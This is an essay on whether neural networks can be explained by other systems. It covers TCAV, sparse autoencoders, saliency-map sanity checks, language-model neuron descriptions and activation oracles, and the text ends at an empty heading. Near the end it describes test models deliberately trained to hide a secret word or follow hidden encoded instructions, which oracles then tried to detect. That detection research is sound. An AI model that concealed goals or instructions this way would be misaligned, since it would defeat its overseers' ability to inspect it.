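# Can an explainer system be built for a neural network that its builders do not fully understand?

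## The argument that no such explainer can be built

An explainer is a system that takes in all or part of a neural network and produces an account, meant for people, of how that network works. Neural networks are the programs behind image recognition, machine translation and chatbots. They acquire their abilities through training and come without any description of how they work. The network to be explained is called the target network. An explainer is hand-written if a programmer specified every step of it, and learned if its behaviour comes from training, as the target's does. In January 2019 Peter Hankins, who wrote the philosophy blog Conscious Entities, gave a short argument that neither kind ought to be possible.

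### What the builders of a network know

A neural network is a very long piece of arithmetic arranged in layers. Its smallest unit, the neuron, takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function:

output = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The x's are the incoming numbers, the w's are the weights, b is the constant, and σ is the function, which often just replaces negative sums with zero. With that function, a neuron with weights 2 and −1 and no constant outputs 2 when it receives 3 and 4, and 0 when it receives 1 and 4. The neurons in one layer pass their outputs to the next. An activation is the list of numbers that a network computes at one layer for one input. In a network that sorts photographs, the input is a list of pixel values and the last layer gives a score for each label.

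A network's builders choose its architecture, which fixes how many neurons there are and how they connect, and a loss function, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the right ones. They also collect the training data, but they do not choose the weights. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, describe training as a search in which a learning algorithm changes the weights step by step to reduce the loss on the training data, after which the builders test the result on data held back from training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of an image network whose first layers come to detect edges and simple shapes, though no programmer wrote a rule for edges, and whose deeper layers combine these into faces or objects.

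The builders of a neural network know a good deal about it. As Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, fewer than 100 lines of code define a network that can learn to recognise objects, and students learn to follow such code in ordinary courses. After training, anyone who has the network can read every weight and compute every activation. Yet neither they nor anyone they knew could say how such a network tells a cat from a dog, except by pointing to the weights. Such a system is opaque, meaning that no person can follow its steps well enough to say why it gives the output it gives. The builders can see all the numbers, but they lack a description, short enough for a person to take in, of the procedure the numbers carry out.

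Some tasks may have no description short enough for a person to understand. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found a short set of rules for playing Go well, and Lillicrap and Kording expect any small set to leave out most of the skill. They also report that researchers could not easily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 adjustable numbers. People could not read the compressed networks either. The argument is a conjecture supported by the compression methods of 2019, and Lillicrap and Kording accept that people may one day understand an ImageNet network.

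### Hankins's argument

Hankins's post *Explaining to humans*, on Conscious Entities, comments on an interview with Been Kim, then a Google Brain researcher who was building a tool to show people what neural networks are doing. The post is informal and only a few paragraphs long. Its argument can be laid out in premises as follows.

1. Nobody understands how a learned explainer works, so the worries about the target come back one level up.
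2. To write an explainer by hand, a programmer must already understand the target.
3. Data can perhaps pass from one party to another, but "understanding just has to happen", and sometimes it fails to happen however helpfully someone presents the information.
4. A good track record supports an explainer only provisionally, because the risk of a sudden failure remains.
5. Real certainty would require people to validate the explainer by understanding, and that understanding is what they lack.

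Premises 1 and 2 form a dilemma about building an explainer. Premises 4 and 5 make the separate point that even if someone had built one, nobody could be sure its explanations were correct. Hankins is less committed to the argument than a numbered list makes him look. He introduces the dilemma with "you'd think" and offers the remark about understanding as a suspicion.

At the start of the post, he also suggests a stronger view, that trained systems probably use sound methods that humans could not understand even in principle. If that were true of a target, no explainer would help and the dilemma would be superfluous. The dilemma is only interesting for targets that people could understand but do not yet.

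Despite his premises, he does not think Kim is wasting her time, because he takes her aim to be ruling out networks that are definitely unreliable. He thinks it is enough for that purpose that "we do know in general how neural networks and deep learning work".

### How much understanding Kim asked for

In the Quanta Magazine interview *A New Approach to Understanding How Machines Think*, Kim divided her field into two branches. Researchers in one branch treat a network as an object of science and want to know all its details. Those in the other, including Kim, want people to understand "just enough to safely use the tool". She compared the network to a chain saw. She does not fully understand how a chain saw works, but she can learn from the manual how to avoid cutting off her fingers, and she would rather use it than spend five hours with a handsaw.

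Kim's tool measures how strongly a concept that the user picks, such as stripes, affects a network's answer, such as "zebra". A doctor could use it to ask whether a network that diagnoses cancer uses fused glands, which doctors look for. The doctor could also test for a bluish tint in the images, which should not matter, and a high score for blue would expose a fault. When an interviewer asked whether the aim was to create trust rather than understanding, Kim said no. She said that people are gullible and easily persuaded to trust something, and that her purpose is to tell them when a system is not safe to use.

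The chain saw comparison is weaker than it looks, because a chain saw's manual draws on the knowledge of engineers who understand the machine, even if its owner does not. Nobody understands a trained network that way, so its manual would have to be based on tests. Kim reduces how much a user has to understand but leaves open who would vouch for the manual. Hankins notes that a network that looks defective might be using features too subtle for its inspectors to recognize, though he thinks one would have to be very unlucky to encounter such a case. He worries more that legislators will require tools like Kim's everywhere and assume that this solves the problem of networks that work well but remain inscrutable.

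### What "understanding a network" can mean

Kim and Hankins disagree less than it seems, because "understand" covers several different achievements.

One way to understand neural networks is to know how they work in general: what a weight is, how training changes it, and how an output follows from an input. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (2020) treats this as a separate and much broader field than the interpretation of a given trained network. Hankins grants that people have this general knowledge, though it has gaps. Stein and Raidl list several effects in training that researchers are still working to explain, including benign overfitting, in which a network fits even the errors in its training data yet still predicts new data well. They argue that some of the obscurity may be irreducible, because training is sensitive to the starting weights and the data, as other complex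 systems are to their conditions. But these gaps concern how the weights got their values. Once the weights are set, general knowledge is enough to compute the output for any input.

A person may also understand what a particular network computes, meaning the procedure its weights carry out over the whole range of inputs. The builders lack this understanding. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people specify how models learn but not what they learn. Such understanding comes in degrees, and it is not clear that anyone could understand a network fully. According to *How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025), the most faithful explanation is ultimately a complete description of the network, which is too complex for people to understand. Any explanation that a person can use therefore gives up some accuracy to be small enough to follow.

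People can evidently explain part of why a network gave a particular answer while most of the network remains opaque to them. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes an example from Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's language models. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered Austin, and the researchers found that a representation of Texas was active as it did so. They replaced it with a representation of California, and the answer changed to Sacramento. Such a deliberate change, made to test whether the output changes as an explanation predicts, is called an intervention. This one gave the researchers good reason to believe that the model had reached its answer through an intermediate step. They also state that their method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts, and that they do not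 understand how their models do most of the things they do.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation can be convincing but wrong. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction.

When Anthropic asked its model how it had added 36 and 59, the model described the method taught in schools, in which one carries the 1. The researchers' tracing showed that one path in the network had instead estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit, and the two then combined. The model's description was plausible, and the school method does give 95, but the description was not faithful to what the network had done. That conclusion depends on the tracing, which the researchers say may introduce artefacts.

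Jacovi and Goldberg hold that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. This is very close to Hankins's point about certainty, but they conclude that opinions about explanations have no place in the test. One can instead delete the words that an explanation marks as decisive and see whether the prediction changes. They also want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because an explanation loses information by simplifying and will be wrong for some inputs. Any test must be one that the explanation could fail. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) sets this condition because a check that almost any account would pass supports none of them.

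### Where each premise could fail

The premise about learned explainers is that nobody knows in detail what the explainer itself computes, so the same worries apply to it. The first part is true more or less by definition. The second assumes that people can judge an explainer's output only by knowing how the explainer produced it. In other fields, people often judge results without knowing how they were produced. For example, anyone can check a proposed factorisation of a large number by multiplying the factors, whatever method produced them. The premise would be false if people could check a learned explainer's statements against the target network one at a time, without looking inside the explainer. Hankins would be right if every such check relied on another opaque system.

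The premise about hand-written explainers uses "understand" in two senses. A programmer needs to understand how networks work in general to write the program, but people use the program to understand one particular target. Similarly, someone can write a debugger, a tool that displays what another program is doing step by step, without knowing which programs people will use it on. A single hand-written explainer would refute the premise as it stands if the people who wrote it learned something true from it about a target's procedure that they had not known before. Hankins could narrow the premise by saying that general knowledge may be enough to write a program that reports numbers, but that picking out the numbers that matter and naming them in human terms takes some prior idea of what the target is doing. A counterexample to this narrower premise would have to produce an explanation rather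 than measurements that people still have to interpret.

The remark that understanding "just has to happen" is about the person receiving the explanation, whether it covers networks in general, one network or one answer. Hankins says that understanding *sometimes* fails to occur, which few people would deny and which does not make an explainer impossible. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (2025) offers some theoretical support. It models explanation as a search through networks of knowledge and finds that explanation can fail even with complete knowledge, perfect communication and aligned incentives, and that a more knowledgeable explainer may find it harder to succeed. This shows that failure is possible under the model's assumptions, but not how often it happens to actual readers. Hankins's argument needs the stronger premise that an explainer's output cannot *reliably* bring about understanding.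 It would be evidence against that premise if readers who had studied such output could regularly work out new cases of a kind they could not work out before.

Hankins's premise about track records is well supported, whichever sense of "understand" is used, because it rests on the ordinary problem of inferring from cases one has seen to cases one has not. Barez and colleagues note that two models with identical outputs may compute them in radically different ways, one of them by a shortcut that breaks under new conditions. The same applies to learned explainers. Even the record Hankins has in mind, of correctly identifying which systems work and which will fail, would not show that the explanations were faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine an explainer that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions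 without learning anything about how the model decides. To refute the premise, someone would have to show that the tested cases cover, or provably represent, all the cases that matter. Someone could also accept the premise and reply that provisional grounds are good enough for the purpose, which is roughly Kim's position.

The last premise requires understanding of a whole network, though Hankins does not make clear whether he means the explainer or the target. The premise combines two claims, that only understanding can give certainty and that this understanding is unavailable. The first claim would be false if a proof could guarantee an explanation and a simple program, which people do understand, could check the proof. If Hankins means the target, the second claim is true before the explainer has done its work, but whether it stays true afterwards is in dispute.

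## Explainers written by hand

The tool that Hankins's post discusses is a good test of his premise that nobody can write an explainer for a target without already understanding it. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) named the tool testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) and specified every step of the method.

### How TCAV works

Suppose a user wants to know whether stripes matter when an image network labels a photograph "zebra". The user collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures. The program runs both sets through the target and records the activations at one layer. Each picture's activations form a point in a space with one dimension per neuron in that layer. The program then fits a linear classifier, a flat boundary that separates the striped pictures from the random ones as well as possible. The concept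 activation vector, v, is the arrow of length 1 that is perpendicular to this boundary and points to the striped side.

Next, the program goes through photographs of zebras. For each one it computes the gradient of the zebra score, a list of numbers that give the rate at which the score rises as each neuron's output rises. It multiplies the gradient by v, entry by entry, and adds up the products:

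S = gradient · v

This sum is the directional derivative, the rate at which the zebra score changes as the activation moves slightly in the direction of "striped".

Suppose the layer has two neurons, v is (0.8, 0.6), and the gradient for one photograph is (0.6, −0.2). Then S = 0.6 × 0.8 + (−0.2) × 0.6 = 0.48 − 0.12 = 0.36. S is positive, so a small step towards "striped" would raise the zebra score. A photograph with the gradient (0.1, −0.5) would give S = −0.22. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which S is positive. If S is positive for 80 out of 100, the score is 0.8.

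Any set of pictures will produce a vector, even a set with nothing in common. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with a new batch of random pictures each time. They use a t-test, a standard statistical test, to check whether the scores differ from 0.5, and discard the concept if they do not. In one layer of an image network, dots got a high score for zebras but failed the test.

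### What the programmer had to know

To write this program, a programmer has to know the chain rule, the rule of calculus that computers use to calculate gradients one layer at a time. The programmer also has to know enough about the target's architecture to read the activations at a chosen layer. TCAV also relies on a general hypothesis about networks, supported by earlier experiments with linear classifiers, that a concept can correspond to a direction in the activation space. But the programmer does not have to know what any neuron in the target responds to, or whether the target uses stripes.

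One step of TCAV involves training, because the program fits the classifier to the pictures. But the classifier is only a weighted sum with one weight per neuron, so a person can say exactly what it does. Since TCAV has no opaque step, it is reasonable to count it as hand-written.

Some of what Kim and colleagues found with their method was unsurprising, such as that red matters for "fire engine". Other results confirmed suspicions. The concept "female" was highly relevant to the label "apron", although nobody had trained the network to recognise gender. The most informative case was a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 to 4. One type of aneurysm had a fairly high score for grade 1, although doctors take it as a sign of a higher grade. This fitted the network's frequent mistake of grading mild cases as moderate. The doctor who advised the researchers said she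 would like to tell the network to give the aneurysms less weight for grade 1.

Kim and colleagues checked such results against an approximate ground truth, or independently known right answer. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written into the image, and the captions were more reliable for some networks than for others. They then tested each network on pictures without captions, where a network that had relied on the captions would do badly. All four recognised cabs mainly from the picture, and the TCAV scores agreed. For cucumbers, networks trained with less reliable captions relied more on the picture, and their TCAV scores for the picture were higher. The experiment covers only a choice between two very different concepts.

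Even so, the premise is false as Hankins put it. The people who wrote TCAV used it to learn something about networks they did not understand. A narrower premise still holds: picking out and naming the numbers that matter takes some prior idea of what to look for. With TCAV, that idea comes from the user, who has to think of stripes before the program can test for them.

### What the user has to get right

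Kim told Quanta Magazine that this reliance on the user is an advantage, because medical specialists usually have a list of concepts they care about. The eye doctor was excited to be able to test her many hypotheses about the network. Kim also said that her group was writing up a version that discovers concepts automatically. But TCAV itself cannot reveal a concept that nobody has thought of, so it does not address Hankins's worry about features too subtle for people to recognise. The user must also be able to show the concept in the kind of data the network takes, and Kim pointed out that this is hard for a concept such as love.

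Concepts also overlap. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, generated pictures of coloured and textured shapes so that they could control which concepts occurred together. In one version of the data, only triangles could be red. They trained a network on it to recognise striped triangles, and red got a high TCAV score, although the label did not depend on colour. Because the network found all 2,374 striped triangles among 5,000 test pictures, Nicolson and colleagues infer that it probably did not use red and that the score was misleading. But everything red in that data was a triangle, so the network could have treated red as extra evidence for a triangle without ever making a mistake. TCAV scores cannot show whether it did, because the vectors for "red" and "triangle" point in similar directions. Kim and colleagues had foreseen overlap and suggested training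 the classifier to separate a concept from related ones, such as stripes from dots and meshes, instead of from random pictures.

The measured influence of a concept can depend on the layer chosen. In the same artificial data, the concept "cross" had a positive influence on one label at one layer and a negative influence at the next, even though the classifiers recognised shapes with over 93% accuracy at every layer. Nicolson and colleagues also tested an ImageNet network and measured how consistent the direction of a concept's influence was across layers. Complete disagreement was rare, at 2.1% of the combinations of concept and label. But in 14% of combinations, at least a quarter of the layers gave the opposite direction to the rest, compared with 23% in the artificial data. The researchers suspect that vectors from different layers capture different aspects of a concept, and they advise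 users to test several layers. *Concept Boundary Vectors* (2024) presents another way of computing the vectors that typically gives more consistent results between layers.

In medicine, where Kim hoped the method would be useful, it can be hard to get a good vector. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network to detect melanoma, a skin cancer, and tried to find vectors for the signs that dermatologists look for. With random pictures for comparison, the classifiers were right only 50 to 65% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy rose to 60 to 75% when the comparison pictures came from cases in which the sign was absent. Classifiers for distractions, such as a ruler in the photograph, were right 80 to 90% of the time. A weak classifier may mean that the network does not represent the sign, or that the 70 example pictures were not good enough, and the user cannot easily tell which.

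The vector also varies between runs because, as *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) points out, it depends on which random pictures the user draws and on chance in the classifier's training. More pictures make the vector more stable, but they may not stabilize the score. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to TCAV counting an S of 0.36 and an S of 0.001 each as one positive example, even though a tiny change in v can make the second negative. If a concept has almost no influence, many photographs have an S this close to zero, and the score remains nearly random however many pictures the user adds. *α-TCAV* replaces the count with a smooth function, Φ(αS), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and α sets how sharply it rises. With α = 5, an S of 0.36 counts as 0.96 and an S of 0.001 as only 0.50.

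Critics could identify these faults because they could see exactly what TCAV computes, which is an advantage a hand-written explainer has over a learned one.

### Sparse autoencoders, a mixed case

A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. The programmer specifies what the dictionary has to achieve but not its contents, so nobody has to name the concepts in advance. The resulting explainer is partly hand-written and partly learned.

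The method assumes that a network represents more features than a layer has neurons, by giving each feature its own direction in the activation space, and that only a few features are present at a time. Researchers call this the superposition hypothesis. It would explain why a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard equations. An encoder, which is one layer of neurons, turns the activation x into a list of amounts z₁ to zₘ, most of them zero and none negative. A decoder then adds up the dictionary entries d₁ to dₘ in those amounts, together with a constant b:

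x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + b

Training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary to reduce this loss, averaged over a very large number of activations:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction, and the second is a penalty on the amounts used. The programmer chooses λ, the weight on the penalty. Suppose x is (3, 4), b is zero, and the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Three times the first entry plus four times the second gives x exactly, with a penalty of 7λ. Five times the third entry also gives x exactly, with a penalty of 5λ, so training pushes towards the one-entry description. Some versions drop the penalty and limit the number of non-zero amounts directly. For Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model, Korznikov and colleagues used a dictionary of 73,728 entries, 32 times the length of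 the activation, and allowed about 80 to 320 of them at a time.

Someone can write the loss without naming any concept or knowing anything about the particular target. But after training, the dictionary is only a table of numbers. Someone still has to look at the texts for which an entry is active and say what they have in common. Because there are so many entries, researchers usually give this job to a language model. Early work on small models found entries for DNA sequences and legal terminology. By mid-2024, according to Barez and colleagues, researchers were extracting features from models with billions of parameters.

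Sparse autoencoders also count against much of the narrower premise, because people can pick out the numbers without any idea of what the target is doing, and need one only to name them afterwards. The remaining difficulty is that a label describes when an entry is active, which may not be what the target uses it for.

In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) tested whether GPT-2 small, an early language model, could complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. A sparse autoencoder produced entries that were strongly active for one name and hardly active for others. Switching these entries off weakened the model's preference for the right name by about 0.7, compared with an average preference of 3.73. Yet with fifteen of them off at once, the model still chose correctly for 98% of the prompts. Someone who had read only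 the entries' labels would have expected a much larger effect. Munigety argues that such partial influence is typical of real language models, but one researcher's test of one small model on one task is weak evidence for that.

### Randomizing the network's weights

Research on saliency maps shows that hand-written explainers, if they are possible after all, are subject to the same doubts as learned ones. A saliency map marks the pixels that matter most to a network's answer. In the simplest version, the program computes the gradient of the label's score with respect to each pixel and displays large values as bright spots. People can inspect every step. But when Kim and colleagues showed maps from two refined versions of this method to 50 people in their caption experiment, the people correctly judged whether the picture or the caption mattered more to the network only 52% of the time, where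 guessing would give 50%. They were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer, Kim and colleagues devised a test of whether a saliency map depends on what the network has learned. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the map at each stage. Randomizing the weights destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains what it learned should change. They ran the test on a large ImageNet network and on smaller ones trained on pictures of clothing and handwritten digits.

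Plain gradient maps changed when the researchers randomized the network's layers. Maps from guided backpropagation, a variant that sets negative gradient values to zero on the way back through the layers, did not change no matter how many layers they randomized. In maps from two other methods, the outline of a bird was still visible after the researchers had randomized several blocks of layers, although the positive and negative values lost their correlation with the original map almost at once. Someone who only looked at the pictures could have missed that the network no longer worked.

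Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on data with shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the labels. Guided backpropagation still highlighted the digit plausibly, although these networks did no better than chance on new pictures. An edge detector, which outlines shapes without using a network, produced images very similar to some of the saliency maps. Outlines look convincing because people expect the object to be what matters. A programmer could therefore understand every line of guided backpropagation and still mistake an outline of the input for an explanation of the network.

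The test required no understanding of the target, so people can sometimes catch a bad explainer without the understanding that Hankins says they lack. A map that stays the same cannot be about the learned weights, but passing the test does not show that a map is correct.

Researchers dispute how much a failure shows. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the outcome depends on the data. Its experiments used pictures containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label, and its maps differed visibly from those for a random network, so it passed, as plain gradients did. This suggests that the original result was partly due to the pictures used, which had a single prominent object and little else to highlight. Guided backpropagation is still uninformative about such pictures, because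 its maps for them stayed the same when the network was random.

TCAV's significance test cannot replace this one, because it randomizes the pictures and does not change the network. The caption experiment is better evidence that TCAV scores depend on what a network has learned, since networks trained differently got different scores for cucumbers.

### The same test for sparse autoencoders

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the idea to language models. Most language models are transformers, an architecture that handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The researchers used trained models from the open Pythia family, with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of each model and of several random versions of it. One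 random version had the weights the model started with before training. For the others, they drew new weights at random with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. As a control, they fed the trained model fresh noise in place of every token.

The researchers drew 100 dictionary entries from each sparse autoencoder. A larger language model wrote a label for each entry from texts in which it was active, then had to use the label to tell correctly marked tokens from wrongly marked ones. In the largest model tested, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, and only the control scored close to chance. In the smallest models, the random versions did worse than the trained ones. Measures of how well the autoencoders rebuilt the activations were also similar for trained and random versions in many settings.

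The labels for a random network can be correct. Its weights are fixed, so the same token always enters the computation as the same list of numbers, and an entry that is active only for the word "the" can be labelled accurately. Heap and colleagues therefore measured how widely each entry's activity spread over different tokens. In the trained model the spread grew from early to late layers, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things, but in the random versions it stayed low. The labelling score did not reflect this difference. Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score is not evidence of learned computation. They do not conclude that sparse autoencoders find nothing in trained models, and they cite earlier work on chess in which the autoencoders extracted considerably more from trained networks than from random ones.

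Korznikov and colleagues reversed the design, using a trained target but restricting the training of the sparse autoencoder. One version fixed the dictionary at random values, another fixed the encoder at random values, and a third kept each dictionary entry close to its random starting direction. If the usual measures track dictionary quality, the fully trained autoencoders should have scored much higher than these versions.

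| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding the activation | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Labelling the entries | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a given concept with a few entries | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making a targeted change to the model's output | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The partly random autoencoders still learned a good deal, which makes these results less damning. In the third version, for instance, a dictionary entry could turn by up to 37 degrees from its starting direction. Perhaps a little learning is enough to find useful entries. But the results do show that none of the four measures is enough to establish that a dictionary is the one the target uses.

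Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some common and some very rare, so that they could check which ones sparse autoencoders recovered. They trained four types of sparse autoencoder on this data. All four reconstructed the activations equally well, accounting for 71% of the variance, but the best recovered 43% of the true features and the other three between 7 and 9%, nearly all of them common ones. The artificial data follow the superposition hypothesis exactly, which should have made the task easier than it is with a real network. A real network also comes with no list of true features, so a user who saw four equally good reconstructions could not tell which autoencoder was the best.

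## Explainers trained on answers already known

An obvious way to get a learned explainer is to have a language model describe another network, since language models can write fluent descriptions of almost anything. But fluency is not evidence that a description is faithful. Researchers need correct answers to train or score such an explainer, and for most questions about a trained network, nobody has them. They have therefore begun with questions whose answers they could look up or compute.

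### Descriptions of single neurons

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4, a large language model from OpenAI, describe the neurons of a much smaller one, GPT-2 XL. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, go through the method step by step. The researchers ran 50,000 text excerpts through the target and recorded how active a neuron was on each token. They showed GPT-4 the 20 excerpts on which the neuron was most active, along with the numbers, and asked for a short description of what the neuron responds to. Another language model, the simulator, then received only the description and some text, and predicted how active the neuron would be on each token. The score is the correlation between the predictions and the true activations:

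r = Σ(a − ā)(s − s̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(s − s̄)²)

In this formula, a is the true activation on a token, s is the simulated one, ā and s̄ are their averages, and Σ is the sum over all tokens. Suppose the true activations on four tokens are 0, 2, 8 and 0, and the simulator predicts 1, 1, 9 and 1. The averages are 2.5 and 3. The true values differ from their average by −2.5, −0.5, 5.5 and −2.5, and the predictions differ from theirs by −2, −2, 6 and −2. The products of these differences add up to 44. The squared differences add up to 43 for the true values and 48 for the predictions, so r = 44 / √(43 × 48), or about 0.97. The score is nearly perfect even though every prediction is off by one, because correlation measures only whether the predictions rise and fall with the true values.

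Computing this score does not require knowing what the neuron does, since the true activations come from running the target. This partly answers Hankins's worry about learned explainers. GPT-4 is opaque, but people can compare the predictions made from its description with the target's activations. But the simulator is also a language model, so its errors may cause a low score. Bills and colleagues also worried that descriptions might help the simulator in ways that people could not follow. To check, they asked people to judge the descriptions, and people preferred those with higher scores.

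Most descriptions scored badly. OpenAI's announcement of the same title reports that GPT-4 described all 307,200 neurons, and that over 1,000 of the descriptions scored at least 0.8. Humans wrote better descriptions than GPT-4, and most of the well-described neurons were not very interesting. Scores rose slowly with the size of the explainer but fell steeply with the size of the target. This is discouraging because people most want to understand the large models.

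Some of the trouble arose because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. In one layer, the neurons' average score was 0.147. Bills and colleagues searched the same layer for directions in the activation space that were easier to describe, and these averaged 0.718. The search adjusted each direction to raise its score, so the comparison somewhat overstates their advantage. Still, many neurons may have no short description for any explainer to find.

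### High scores for wrong descriptions

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 of the roughly 1,700 descriptions that had scored at least 0.8. For each one, they had a language model write sentences containing things that fit the description, and they searched a large body of text for words on which the neuron was active. They checked the resulting sentences by hand. The neurons were active on only 64% of the texts that fitted their descriptions, and only 50% of the texts on which they were active fitted the descriptions. One neuron described as responding to days of the week was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday".

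The original score could miss such errors because it used only ten excerpts per neuron, five with the highest activations and five drawn at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that is active only on "2000" and a description that reads "year 2000 and 2001". The five top excerpts all contain "2000", so the description fits them. The error shows up only if a random excerpt contains "2001". If one excerpt in 1,000 does, the chance that five random excerpts include one is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%. In the other 99.5% of cases, the description can get a perfect score even though half of what it names is wrong.

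Huang and colleagues also used interventions to test whether the target uses the neurons as described. Given "The year after 2023 is", the target continues with 2024. If certain neurons carry the year, then giving them the values they have for "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. On most tasks of this type, choosing neurons by their GPT-4 descriptions worked about as well as choosing them at random. Selecting neurons whose measured activations tracked the concept worked much better, so the target contained groups of neurons that mattered for these tasks, but the descriptions failed to identify them. No single neuron that Huang and colleagues tried was enough to change an answer.

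Many descriptions are also too vague to be clearly right or wrong. Over 30% of them contain the phrase "related to". A neuron described as "mentions of pizza and related food items" might respond to all Italian food or only to pizza toppings. In conversation, a listener could ask what the speaker meant, but a reader of 300,000 stored descriptions cannot. Huang and colleagues suggest that a programming language might be a better medium, which would make the descriptions testable, though fewer people could read them.

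Researchers still use this method, now often for the dictionary entries of sparse autoencoders, and they still disagree about the scoring. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open language models, gives the example of an entry that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word stop" is too broad, and "stop after don't" is too narrow. EleutherAI argues that scoring by simulation penalises the broad one too little. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) criticises evaluations that never check whether the texts that fit a description activate the neuron. It still uses correlation, but between the activations and people's judgements of whether the concept is present. Keeping correlation is compatible with what Huang and colleagues found, because the fault in their example was the choice of excerpts, and any measure will miss an error if the sample lacks the texts that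 would expose it.

### Putting questions to an activation

GPT-4 received only texts and a measure of how active one neuron was on them. An activation oracle is a language model that takes a target model's activations as input and is trained to answer questions about them. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) made theirs by further training a copy of the target model. They built on LatentQA, an earlier technique that other researchers had used for narrower sets of questions.

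Suppose someone wants to know whether the target takes a film review to be positive. The target reads the review, and a program saves the activations at one layer for, say, three tokens. The oracle's prompt consists of the layer number, three question marks as placeholders, and the question "Is this a positive sentiment?" After the oracle's second layer has processed the prompt, the program adds one saved activation at each placeholder:

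h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

Here h is the oracle's own activation at the placeholder, v is the saved activation, and ‖ ‖ is a vector's length. If h is (3, 4) and v is (0, 2), then h has length 5, v is rescaled to (0, 5), and h′ is (3, 4) + (0, 5) = (3, 9). The formula gives v the same length as h without changing its direction, so that the oracle can take activations from different layers without further adjustment. The oracle then answers as usual.

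Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about a million examples. Some came from conversations in which a chatbot had instructions to behave a certain way, such as talking like a pirate, and the question might be about its tone. Others came from seven existing collections of labelled texts, turned into yes-or-no questions such as whether a statement is true. In the rest, the oracle had to produce the words just before or after the tokens whose activations it received, so any text could supply the right answer.

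All of these answers are facts about the text, which people know without looking inside the network. Nobody had to know whether or how the target represents a pirate's tone. Karvonen and colleagues hoped that an oracle would learn to read activations to answer such questions, and that the skill would carry over to questions for which they had no training answers.

Researchers tested the oracles on model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known hidden trait. In one set, based on the word game Taboo, each model gave hints about a secret word it had been trained never to say. The oracles had been trained only on activations from the original model, and the secret word was not in the text. They named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internal activity. Another model followed hidden, encoded instructions. The oracle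 was right about these 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method.

Karvonen and colleagues also taught models facts about 100 invented people, such as their favourite foods. The model then read only "My name is" followed by a name, and the oracle had to say what that person liked to eat. Oracles for openly available models were right about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for the same models without oracle training. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time. The oracles could not have answered by reconstructing the text, because the food was not in it. These results are good evidence that oracles can read information from activations that they were never trained to report, although they got most of these questions wrong. Some of the errors may come from the target models, which answered open questions about the invented people well but did little better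 than chance on yes-or-no versions.

Training on more varied examples helped. Karvonen and colleagues tried twelve combinations of model and test, and the full mixture of examples gave the best result in ten. Most scores still rose when they added the word-prediction examples but kept the total at 400,000, so the gain did not come only from having more data. The oracles could also interpret differences between two models' activations, though they had never seen such differences in training. Given these differences and a harmless prompt, an oracle could tell that one model had been further trained on risky financial advice. It did about as well as an earlier method that needed tuning for each task.

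### Wrong, vague and missing answers

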